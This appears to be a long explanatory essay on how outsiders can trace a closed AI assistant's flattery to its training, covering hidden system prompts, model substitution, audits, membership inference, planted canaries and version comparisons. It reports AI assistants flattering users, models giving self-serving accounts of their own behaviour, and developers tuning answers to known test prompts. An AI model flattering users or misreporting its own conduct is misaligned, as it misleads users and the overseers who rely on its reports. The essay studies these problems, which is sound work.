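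OpenAI attributes the habit to a feedback loop. The reward made the words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became training examples, and the examples reinforced the habit. More than one cause was therefore at work, whereas the café calculation assumes only one. An outsider could add "both the reward and the instruction set" to that calculation as a fourth candidate, but it would predict the flattery about as well as either alone, so the outputs still would not show which candidate was right. OpenAI has not fully separated the causes either. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but does not report the effect of each step separately.

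The public had much less information. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, OpenAI published the code of its Codex programming tool earlier that week, including a system prompt that told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins unless they were clearly relevant. The prompt suppressed a habit that came from training, so an outsider who tested only the finished product could have underestimated the habit.

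### What can go wrong with the API test

The likelihood of 0.05 assumes that a request sent without a system prompt reaches the model without one. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found reason to doubt this for OpenAI's API. GPT-5 gave the correct date, which a model cannot know from its training. When Willison supplied a system prompt asking for French, the model still gave the correct date, but in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

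In October 2026 Parikh found that GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 still gave the correct date, while GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models did not. A one-line question to xAI's Grok 4.7 used 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o, which suggests that long text had been added to the question. Parikh could not see the text or tell whether it came from the developer or from OpenRouter, the intermediary that passed on the requests.

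A hidden instruction to be warm could make a model flatter users, though a hidden date is unlikely to. Suppose the outsider allows for such an instruction by raising the likelihood of the test result, given that the system prompt is the cause, from 0.05 to 0.3. The probability that the system prompt is the cause then ends at about 8% instead of 1%. If the same hidden prompt were certain to be in both the app and the API, that likelihood would be 0.9 and the test would provide no evidence about the cause.

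Routing can also mislead an outsider about which model wrote a reply. In Claude's apps, when a safety check blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, an Opus model answers by default, and Anthropic labels the reply with that model's name. Other companies may be less open about substitutions. Parikh tested 96 OpenRouter services that claimed to run particular open models and found one that sold Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. The seller was an outside host, not the model's developer, but outsiders who buy access through an intermediary should check for such substitutions.

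Safety filters make refusals harder to trace to a model's training. The checks on Fable 5 are separate, smaller AI systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, so a refusal may reflect how the company trained the filter rather than the model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API marks refusals by these filters with a special code, which lets outsiders set them aside. But identical questions may still get different treatment, because the filters also read memory, files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also mentions work on considering an account's "trust signals".

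A change to the product can also look like a change to the model. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the software around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. It told users about this one in the product.
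- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations.
- On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to keep replies short, which hurt the quality of the code.

Because the changes affected different users at different times, they looked like a general decline in the model. Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its own tests at first. An outsider who tested only Claude Code might have blamed new training. Comparing it with the API, which was unaffected, would have pointed to the product as the cause.

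Finally, a model's replies to the same prompt can vary widely. Parikh cites a test in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct replies in 1,000 attempts, even at its least random setting. If an assistant flatters people in 60% of replies, an estimate from 20 replies will be off by 15 percentage points or more about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 replies, an error that large is extremely unlikely. A larger sample solves this problem, but it doesn't correct for a hidden prompt or a substituted model, which can distort every reply in the same direction.

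### Can the model explain its own training?

Suppose an outsider asks the assistant why it flatters people, and it answers that it learned to do so from user ratings. A model could give this answer whatever its own history, because the web has many descriptions of companies training chatbots on ratings. The answer would then be about as likely under either training cause, and the ratio would stay at 5 to 3.

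Research on models' descriptions of themselves gives little reason to trust what they say about their training. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine evaluations on models from six developers to test whether the models could predict their own behaviour, which is arguably easier than recounting their training. In the sycophancy evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, and asked it to predict how often it would do so in each subject.

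Across the evaluations, the average correlation between models' predictions of their own behaviour and their actual behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the models about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, the answers predicted each model's behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models' predictions seem to contain some information about how AI assistants behave but little that is specific to each model. Frontier models were no better at predicting their own behaviour.

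The models also tended to err in their own favour. They almost always denied that they would give in to a user who objected, and they predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. An assistant's denial that it flatters people is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't.

Special training can make self-reports more informative. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) presents a method that gets fine-tuned models to describe what they have learned, with roughly half as many false reports as an earlier method. In three tests where narrow training had caused broad misbehaviour (emergent misalignment), the reports mostly described the misbehaviour rather than the data that had caused it. Such reports would help an auditor find out what a model has learned, but not trace the behaviour to its source. The method also requires the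 fine-tuned model and its training data, and its developers have not tested it on behaviour acquired through reinforcement learning.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examines what models write about having experiences. It argues that if researchers alter a model's internal activity and its self-report changes, this shows that the report depends on that activity, but not that it depends on the state it describes. The same applies to a model's explanation of why it flatters people. "I learned this from user ratings" could come from human writing about chatbots, or from answers the developer wrote for such questions, even if neither had anything to do with what caused the flattery.

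### What black-box audits can establish

Casper and colleagues call black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur argue that it is the minimum every auditor should have. These positions are compatible. It helps to separate each paper's claims about measuring behaviour from its claims about causes.

Cen and Alur's main argument is that the same training data and code could produce many different models, whereas a reply comes from the particular system under test. If an assistant flatters people in 600 of 1,000 replies, its developer cannot refute the finding by showing that the training data looked balanced.

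One proposal is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor might start by presuming that the assistant flatters people in no more than 20% of replies to doubtful business plans. The auditor then decides which plans count as a fair sample and how much risk of a false accusation to accept, and rejects the presumption if more replies are flattering than it can plausibly explain. If 600 of 1,000 replies were flattering, the auditor could easily reject it. Failing to reject the presumption doesn't prove it, though.

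What the auditor presumes also determines who has to supply the evidence. The developer has no incentive to reveal anything unless the auditor presumes that the assistant is unacceptable, which gives the developer a reason to share evidence that would clear the assistant.

Casper and colleagues object that the results of black-box measurement may not generalise. No auditor can test more than a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and the choice of prompts can bias the result. A developer who knows the test can change the answers to its prompts without fixing the underlying fault. A finite number of queries can therefore reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, rule one out.

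One example is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only look for pandering in the model's replies. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor could check whether the model internally distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it does not, that is stronger evidence that it will not pander in this way than finding no pandering in its replies.

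Hidden prompts and account-based filtering could make an auditor's black-box results differ from what other users see, so Cen and Alur are too confident when they write that such results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice. They leave ensuring that audit evidence reflects the deployed system to future work.

The two papers largely agree about causes. Casper and colleagues write that black-box evaluations can show only that a problem exists, and that other kinds of access allow a clearer diagnosis. They also warn that changing parts of a prompt to find out which part produced a reply often misidentifies the cause. Even a correct result would identify a cause in the prompt rather than in the training.

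Cen and Alur accept that access to the trained model reveals nothing about the developer's reasoning or intentions, which much of US law considers when assigning blame. They use Facebook to illustrate what else an auditor might need. Around 2017, its News Feed ranking system gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional posts. The company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Users who saw the angry posts could not see the weighting behind them. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

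## Can outsiders make up for the missing weights and data?

An outsider who wants to trace the café assistant's flattery lacks both the model's weights and its training data. The outsider can analyse a stand-in for the model, which is a different model they train or download. A well-chosen stand-in gives attributions nearly as accurate as the real model would, but only someone who has the training data can use one. Without the data, the outsider can guess which texts the developer used and test each guess against the closed model. These tests work poorly on single texts and better on large collections, and even a successful test doesn't show whether the data affected a behaviour.

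### Stand-ins for the missing weights

Zhang and colleagues describe five situations that differ in what the outsider knows. They use "architecture" to mean the general design of a neural network, such as the transformer that most language models use.

| What the outsider has | Their example | What the outsider analyses |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture, and outputs on request | GPT-3 | A stand-in with the same architecture, which can also learn to imitate the outputs |
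| The architecture only | A model described in a blog post but never released | A stand-in with the same architecture |
| Outputs on request only | Suno AI, a music generator | A stand-in with a guessed architecture, which can also learn to imitate the outputs |
| Nothing | A bank's internal risk model | A stand-in with a guessed architecture |
| The full configuration, but no trained model | A large model before training | The same model, untrained or only pretrained |

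A closed chatbot falls between the first and third rows, because an outsider can assume it is some kind of transformer but usually can't find out the details. In the first four situations, the outsider trains the stand-in on the closed model's own dataset, so the experiments measure only how much accuracy an outsider loses by lacking the weights. Nobody outside the developers has that dataset for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

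Zhang and colleagues chose three target models: a ResNet-9 trained to tell cats from dogs, a transformer that generates piano music, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They retrained each target on 50 random subsets of its data and used the results to check the attributions TRAK produced on various stand-ins. The table gives the linear datamodeling scores, which have a maximum of 1.

| Target | Stand-in | Size relative to target | Score | Score after imitating the target's outputs |
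|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same architecture and size | 1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-9 | Narrower version | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Music transformer, 6 layers | Same architecture and size | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Music transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
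| Music transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 | Same architecture and size | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

A close match in architecture matters more than a match in size. TinyResNet has 1.5% of the target's parameters but scored twice as high as ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution is feasible for an outsider who knows the target's general architecture. That seems a little generous given their results, since ResNet-18 is a residual network like ResNet-9, and the nine-layer music transformer lost more than a third of the score. Knowing only that the target is a transformer may not be enough to choose a good stand-in.

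Training the stand-in to imitate the target's outputs barely helped, even though Zhang and colleagues found that its outputs had moved closer to the target's. Two models can produce nearly the same outputs and still have different gradients, and TRAK uses the gradients. Collecting more replies from the café assistant would therefore do little to improve a stand-in for this purpose.

DistilGPT2 scored almost as well as the real architecture, but it is a compressed copy of GPT-2, and no outsider has a compressed copy of Claude. The test also covered only the last, brief stage of the target's training, in which GPT-2 was fine-tuned on fewer than 5,000 passages. This target was the largest of the three, with about 124 million parameters.

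Even with the right architecture, the score is only 0.169, so using a stand-in model could not lower accuracy by much. Ilyas and Engstrom's exact method is far more accurate, but it has to retrace the target model's own training run, which a stand-in cannot reproduce.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using GPT-2 without fine-tuning it on the dataset. TRAK scored 0.182 this way, compared with 0.161 for the fine-tuned model. This would spare an outsider the fine-tuning. But if a model that has never seen the data predicts the data's effects just as well, the attribution scores may mostly reflect which texts resemble each other, and reveal little about how a particular model learned.

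### Small stand-ins for large models

Even an outsider with the full dataset could not afford to train a model the size of a commercial assistant. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether much smaller models respond to changes in training data as larger ones do. They trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets, measured each model's loss on six sets of test texts, and checked whether the datasets that helped the small models also helped the largest, which had 760 million parameters.

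Changes in the small models' loss generally predicted changes in the large model's loss, even on some tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computing than the large model, tracked it closely. The smallest models, trained with 370 times less computing, predicted poorly on two sets of questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The match was also less reliable for individual test questions than for averages.

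This is promising for someone who suspects a whole dataset, such as the café assistant's batch of user ratings. A researcher could train small models with and without the ratings and expect the effect to go in the same direction in a somewhat larger model. But Khaddaj and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, not a trait like flattery, which a very small model might not show recognisably. Their largest model is also small by commercial standards.

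They tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scores from stand-ins a thousandth the size of the target were almost as good as those from the target's own architecture (0.19 compared with 0.21), although here too the method was weak even with that architecture.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A stand-in model is no use without data to train it on, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current methods still cannot attribute the outputs of a fully black-box model. Outsiders without the data usually turn to membership inference instead.

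Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services could leak this information. A model tends to respond differently to examples it has trained on, and they trained a second model to recognise the difference. For language models, most tests start from the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of the text:

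$$\ell(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here $d$ is the text and $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are its tokens. Training on a text usually raises this score. But a children's rhyme will score higher than a chemistry paper whether or not the model was trained on either, so a useful test has to correct for how predictable the text is. One common correction compares the score with how much a file-compression program can shrink the text. Another uses only the least expected tokens. The strongest tests subtract the score given to the same text by a reference model that is as similar as possible to the target model but was not trained on that text.

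Researchers usually report a test's accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training set scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

All of these tests need the probabilities the model assigns to a text the outsider supplies. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold these probabilities for their flagship models. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) imagine a court or other arbiter getting access to them and running the test on an author's behalf.

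### How dates produced false successes

To check whether a membership test works, researchers need texts that were in the training set and comparable texts that were not. For a while, they often chose these texts by date. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after the start of 2023 as non-members. Only the older pages could have been in the training data of a model trained between those dates.

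But old and new pages differ in many ways unrelated to training. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) sorted the pages without using a language model. A simple classifier based only on which words appeared in a page found 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. The best published membership test had found 43.2% at the same error rate. Similar classifiers beat the published results on all eight benchmarks in the paper.

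Choosing texts from just before and just after the end of data collection only partly solves the problem. Das and colleagues found that research papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a particular conference's template.

Maini and colleagues showed that such a test can wrongly identify texts as training data. They replaced WikiMIA's older pages with Wikipedia passages that the target model had never trained on. A well-known test still rated these passages as members, with an AUC of 0.7 against the newer pages. When they compared members and non-members from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5, because the test had been detecting the age of the text.

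### How well the tests work on a fair comparison

More recent experiments make the two groups of texts alike before testing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known tests, which compares the target with 128 reference models. Under normal training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for targets of every size and was 0.55 for the largest, which had a billion parameters. Repetition made the texts easier to detect. When a small model trained twice on half the data, the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.62 when it trained once on all of it.

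*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters and publicly released training data. It matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best methods, including the simple comparison with file compression, averaged an AUC of 0.68. Its average was 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.67 on post-training data, which is the more likely source of flattery. Detection improved between the 1-billion and 13-billion models but hardly at all after that. Deliberately mismatching the two groups moved the AUCs by up to 0.42, more than twice the gap between the best methods and chance.

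In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment, using the smallest OLMo 2 model. They repeated an official training stage of 50 billion tokens and added one new document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. The developer's released model had gone through the same stage with the same data in the same order, but without the added documents, so it served as a nearly perfect reference.

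Even with that reference, the AUC for documents inserted once was 0.77. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents, the pre-planned test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Banaei and colleagues raised this to 31.4% by refining the score and using a separate threshold for each type of source, but they added these refinements after settling their plan, so this result is exploratory. Without any reference model, the tests did little better than chance.

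Suppose an outsider uses the pre-planned test on 1,000 wedding speeches, 100 of which were in the training data. The test would correctly flag about four of the 100 and wrongly flag about nine of the other 900, so most of its flags would be wrong.

Repetition also made detection easier here. Banaei and colleagues found that the test began to detect most of the research papers they inserted when the training data contained somewhere between four and eight copies of each. After they put both models through the official post-training, which consisted of instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect remained. A finished assistant can therefore still carry traces of documents from an earlier stage of training, though in most cases the traces are too faint to establish whether a particular document was used.

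### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about each document can add up. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership tests do work on language models, but only when the tester has many documents to combine. Testing a collection in this way is called dataset inference. In the version that Maini and colleagues developed, an author provides published texts that the developer may have used, along with similar texts that the author never published, such as drafts. The arbiter then

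1. splits both groups in half and runs many different membership tests on the first halves;
2. fits a simple model that learns which of those tests best separate the published texts from the drafts;
3. applies this model to the second halves and checks whether the two groups' scores differ by more than chance would explain.

Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of models with known training data. Every collection Pythia had trained on produced a p-value below 0.1, while comparisons between two collections it had not trained on never did. They needed about 1,000 passages per collection. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, because even a fair comparison can give a false positive up to one time in ten.

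Banaei and colleagues calculated how many matched pairs of documents a tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number depends heavily on the reference model.

| Reference model | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|
| The same training run without the inserted documents | 13 |
| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 14 |
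| The published checkpoint from before the training stage | 87 |

Thirteen pairs is a small number, and a retrained reference is almost as good as the ideal one. But training one requires the developer's recipe and data. For a closed model, outsiders can't get even the checkpoint in the last row.

The comparison group matters just as much. If the author's drafts are slightly rougher than the published texts, the published texts may be more predictable to the model even if it never trained on them. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) shows that when two groups differ for a reason unrelated to training, the p-value shrinks exponentially as the number of texts grows, so collecting more texts would make a false accusation look more certain.

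Methods that compare behaviour can also produce false accusations. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) reports that an earlier method, DPDLLM, had a false positive rate close to 30% on two of the datasets tested. An innocent developer would have good reason to dispute a finding from such a test.

### Why a membership test is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better tests will not solve this. To prove that a developer used a text $x$, the accuser has to show that the result would be very unlikely if the developer had not used it. Write $T$ for the test's result on the model $f$, $S$ for the results that count as a detection, and $D_0$ for the training set without $x$. The false positive rate is

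$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\right]$$

The probability covers all the models the developer might have produced by training without $x$. To estimate it, the accuser would have to train such models, which requires the rest of the dataset, the training method and enormous computing power. Running the test on other texts doesn't help, because the released model might happen to predict $x$ unusually well without having trained on it.

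Unpublished drafts don't solve the problem either, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" over "Leo Osborne" at random. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability in a passage from them, because it would have trained on reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles. A membership test could therefore wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

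Banaei and colleagues observed a similar effect. The documents they inserted included many research papers, and these made other research papers more predictable, including some they had never inserted. The gain for papers outside the training data was about 4% per token, and inserting a paper added only about another 2%.

The argument shows that membership tests cannot prove a text was in the training data, but they could still give an investigator a lead. To apply Bayes' rule to the café assistant, an outsider would need to know how likely the test result was with and without the text in the training data. Without a reference model, the outsider would mostly be guessing the second probability, so the result should shift their opinion only a little.

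### Planted markers

A sounder approach is to plant the evidence before the developer collects the data. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend random strings, often called canaries. Someone who publishes wedding speeches online could use them as follows:

1. Make a list of possible strings, such as all nine-digit numbers, and pick one at random.
2. Put it on the website where a program that collects web pages will find it but human readers will not, for instance in the page's hidden code.
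3. When a new model comes out, measure how likely it finds the published string and each of the unused ones.
4. Rank the strings. If the published one is near the top, conclude that the model trained on the page.

If the model never trained on the string, nothing connects it to the random choice, so the published string is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The probability of a false accusation is therefore at most

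$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible strings and $k$ is the lowest rank that counts as a detection. With 1,000 strings and a cut-off at the top ten, the risk is at most 1%. The publisher can calculate this without retraining anything or knowing what else was in the dataset. The guarantee depends on the choice being truly random and on nobody copying the string elsewhere.

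The method doesn't work for texts that are already online without a marker, and it still needs the model's probabilities. Failing to find the marker also doesn't show that the developer left the page out of the training data. The developer could have stripped hidden code from web pages, or the model could have failed to retain a string that appeared only once in training.

A watermark is harder to remove because it runs through the whole text. The publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the preference, which a statistical test can detect. According to Zhang, Das and colleagues, the test can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. They also accept a model's word-for-word reproduction of long passages as convincing evidence that it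 trained on them.

In principle, outsiders could also use markers to study the ratings in the café case. They could ask the old version of the assistant to repeat a random string, give the reply a thumbs-up, and look for the string in the updated version. Zhang, Das and colleagues did not test this. Finding the string would show that the company trains on rated conversations, but not that those conversations made the assistant flatter people.

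### Approximating the data from the weights

Membership tests require the outsider to have a candidate text in hand. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start instead from the model and search public text for examples that would have changed it in the same way. Their method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_f$. It looks for a set of texts $B$ in a large public collection that maximises

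$$\sum_{x \in B} \nabla \ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

The difference $\theta_f - \theta_0$ is the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. The method adds texts one at a time so that their combined gradients point in that direction. Gradients shift during training, so Morris and colleagues repeat the calculation at several points on a straight line between the two sets of weights.

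They tested the selected texts by training a fresh copy of the original model on them. When the task was sorting news stories into four categories and the public text was passages from Wikipedia, this copy reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the true training data. In a second test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2, an open model, on web documents and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 3.3 with random texts, 2.3 with the selected texts and 2.0 with the true data.

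However, the selected texts did not look much like the originals. In the Llama test, their distance in meaning from the originals was 1.329, compared with 1.331 for random texts. The method found texts with a similar effect on the model but did not identify the ones the developer used, so an author seeking payment could not rely on it.

Someone investigating flattery might care less about the exact texts. If the method picked out thousands of gushing product reviews, they would suggest what kind of example could have caused the change. But an outsider has neither set of weights for a closed assistant. A developer or an auditor with access to both could try the method on a single fine-tuning stage, although the developer would usually have the real data.

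### Presence and influence

Even a correct finding that a text was in the training data doesn't show how the text affected the model's behaviour. In Banaei and colleagues' main experiment, a single exposure to a document made it about 2% more likely per token on average, but this measures only how the document affected the model's prediction of that same document.

The training texts that are easiest to detect may not be the ones that explain a model's behaviour. Detection works best when the model has seen a text many times, and Shi and colleagues found that curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other data. Flattery, for example, could come from thousands of ordinary conversations that each appeared once and left almost no trace. It could also come from a reward function, which these tests cannot detect.

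An outsider could still combine the two substitutes. Suppose a collection test, run with an arbiter's help, gave good evidence that the café assistant had trained on a public set of conversations. The outsider could then fine-tune one copy of an open model with that set and another without it, and compare how often each praises a doubtful business plan. If the first copy flattered people much more, this would show that the conversations can cause flattery in a model of that kind. The outsider still wouldn't know how much of the assistant's own flattery they caused, because the company's private ratings alone might have been enough to produce it.

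## What does comparing versions of a closed model show?

An outsider without the weights or training data can still run the same tests on two releases of a model, such as the café assistant before and after its update. A good comparison can show when the model's behaviour changed and put limits on the size of the change. It also narrows the possible causes to what the developer changed between releases, though developers often change several things at once.

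### How to run a comparison

1. Choose two dated versions. Some APIs offer snapshots, which the developer presents as fixed, whereas the model behind an app can change without notice.
2. Before collecting any replies, write down what will count as flattery, how large a rise would matter and which statistical test to use.
3. Send both versions the same prompts with the same settings and system prompt. Alternating between the versions makes it less likely that a temporary fault will affect only one of them.
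4. Repeat the prompts, and compare each version with itself to see how much its replies vary by chance.
5. Remove the version labels, shuffle the replies and have someone grade them blind. If a model does the grading, use the same version of it throughout.
6. Run the planned test, and correct the result if it is one of many.

The fourth step keeps an outsider from mistaking randomness for an update. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey, and 27% of the answers differed. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers differed between the March runs and 7.0% between the June runs. Chance could therefore explain only a small part of the difference between versions.

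### How many prompts it takes

Suppose the old assistant flatters people in 10% of replies and the outsider wants to detect a rise to 15%. The number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The result is $2.80^2 \times 0.2175 / 0.0025$, or about 680 prompts per version. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% would take about 60 prompts per version, while detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take nearly 15,000.

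If the outsider sends 680 plans to each version and finds flattery rates of exactly 10% and 15%, the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The outsider can be fairly sure that flattery increased, but can't tell whether it rose slightly or almost doubled.

The formula assumes that every reply is independent. Sending 68 plans ten times each also produces 680 replies, but replies to the same plan tend to be similar. If their correlation were 0.5, the 680 replies would give only about as much precision as 124 independent ones. Using the same plans for both versions recovers some of the lost precision, because a plan that invites praise will raise both counts.

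Testing many traits also makes false alarms more likely. An outsider who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test must meet a threshold of 0.25%. The flattery test would then need about 1,300 plans per version.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

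Chen and colleagues also compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, and many people took the results as proof that the model was getting worse. The table gives figures from the current version of their paper.

| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
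| Programs that passed their tests exactly as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Programs that passed after removal of any text that was not code | 52.0% | 70.0% |

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The first version of the paper checked only whether the code ran as delivered, not whether it was correct. The June model had started putting formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. Chen and colleagues later added the last row of the table, which supports this objection. Once they removed the extra text, the June model's code was better than the earlier model's.

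The prime-number test had a different flaw. In the first version of the paper, it used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". They argue that neither model could do the task, and that the apparent collapse came from testing only primes.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the March model still scored 84%. The choice of composites could explain why this result differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where most composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the expanded test. This doesn't prove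 that GPT-4 used that shortcut, but a high score was possible without searching for factors. Chen and colleagues reproduce one reply in which the March model wrongly described 4,323 as not divisible by 3.

The objection is weaker against the results on sensitive and opinion questions, because these tested willingness to answer, which clearly fell. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) accepted in a later talk that behaviour had changed in response to certain prompts. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

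None of this revealed what OpenAI had changed. Chen and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, including the instruction to reason step by step. Its answers on prime numbers shrank from an average of 638 characters to about four. Worse instruction-following links several of the changes, but it describes the behaviour more generally without identifying a cause in training. They also guessed that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer, but they could not check this. Willison (2023) thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

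### Testing for any change at all

A test of flattery will miss a change in spelling, politics or legal advice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether two sets of replies differ in any way that their measure can detect. The outsider collects replies to the same prompts from both versions and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the two sets:

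$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are replies from the old version to the same prompt, $b$ and $b'$ are replies from the new one, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The function $k$ counts the positions where two replies have the same token.

Suppose the old assistant replies to a plan with "Your plan looks risky" and "Your plan seems risky", and the new one replies with "Your plan looks bold" and "Your plan seems bold". If each word is a token, the two old replies match in three positions, and so do the two new ones. An old reply and a new one match in 2.5 positions on average, so the distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2.5 = 1. If the versions were the same, the distance would be close to zero.

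To find out whether chance could produce a distance this large, the outsider shuffles the replies between the two sets many times, recalculating the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. Four replies are far too few for this test, but it does not need many more. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, it had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantisation (storing a model's parameters with less precision to save money).

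Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an open model, on 1,000 examples of computer code, then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. Even after one pass through the code, the test detected the change more than half the time. This helps outsiders detect that a model has changed, but makes it harder for them to work out why. If training on code changes how a model writes about history, the subject on which an outsider notices a change may have little to do with the data that caused it.

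In a summer 2024 test of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, 11 gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. For a closed model, an outsider can instead compare new replies with ones saved earlier from the same API.

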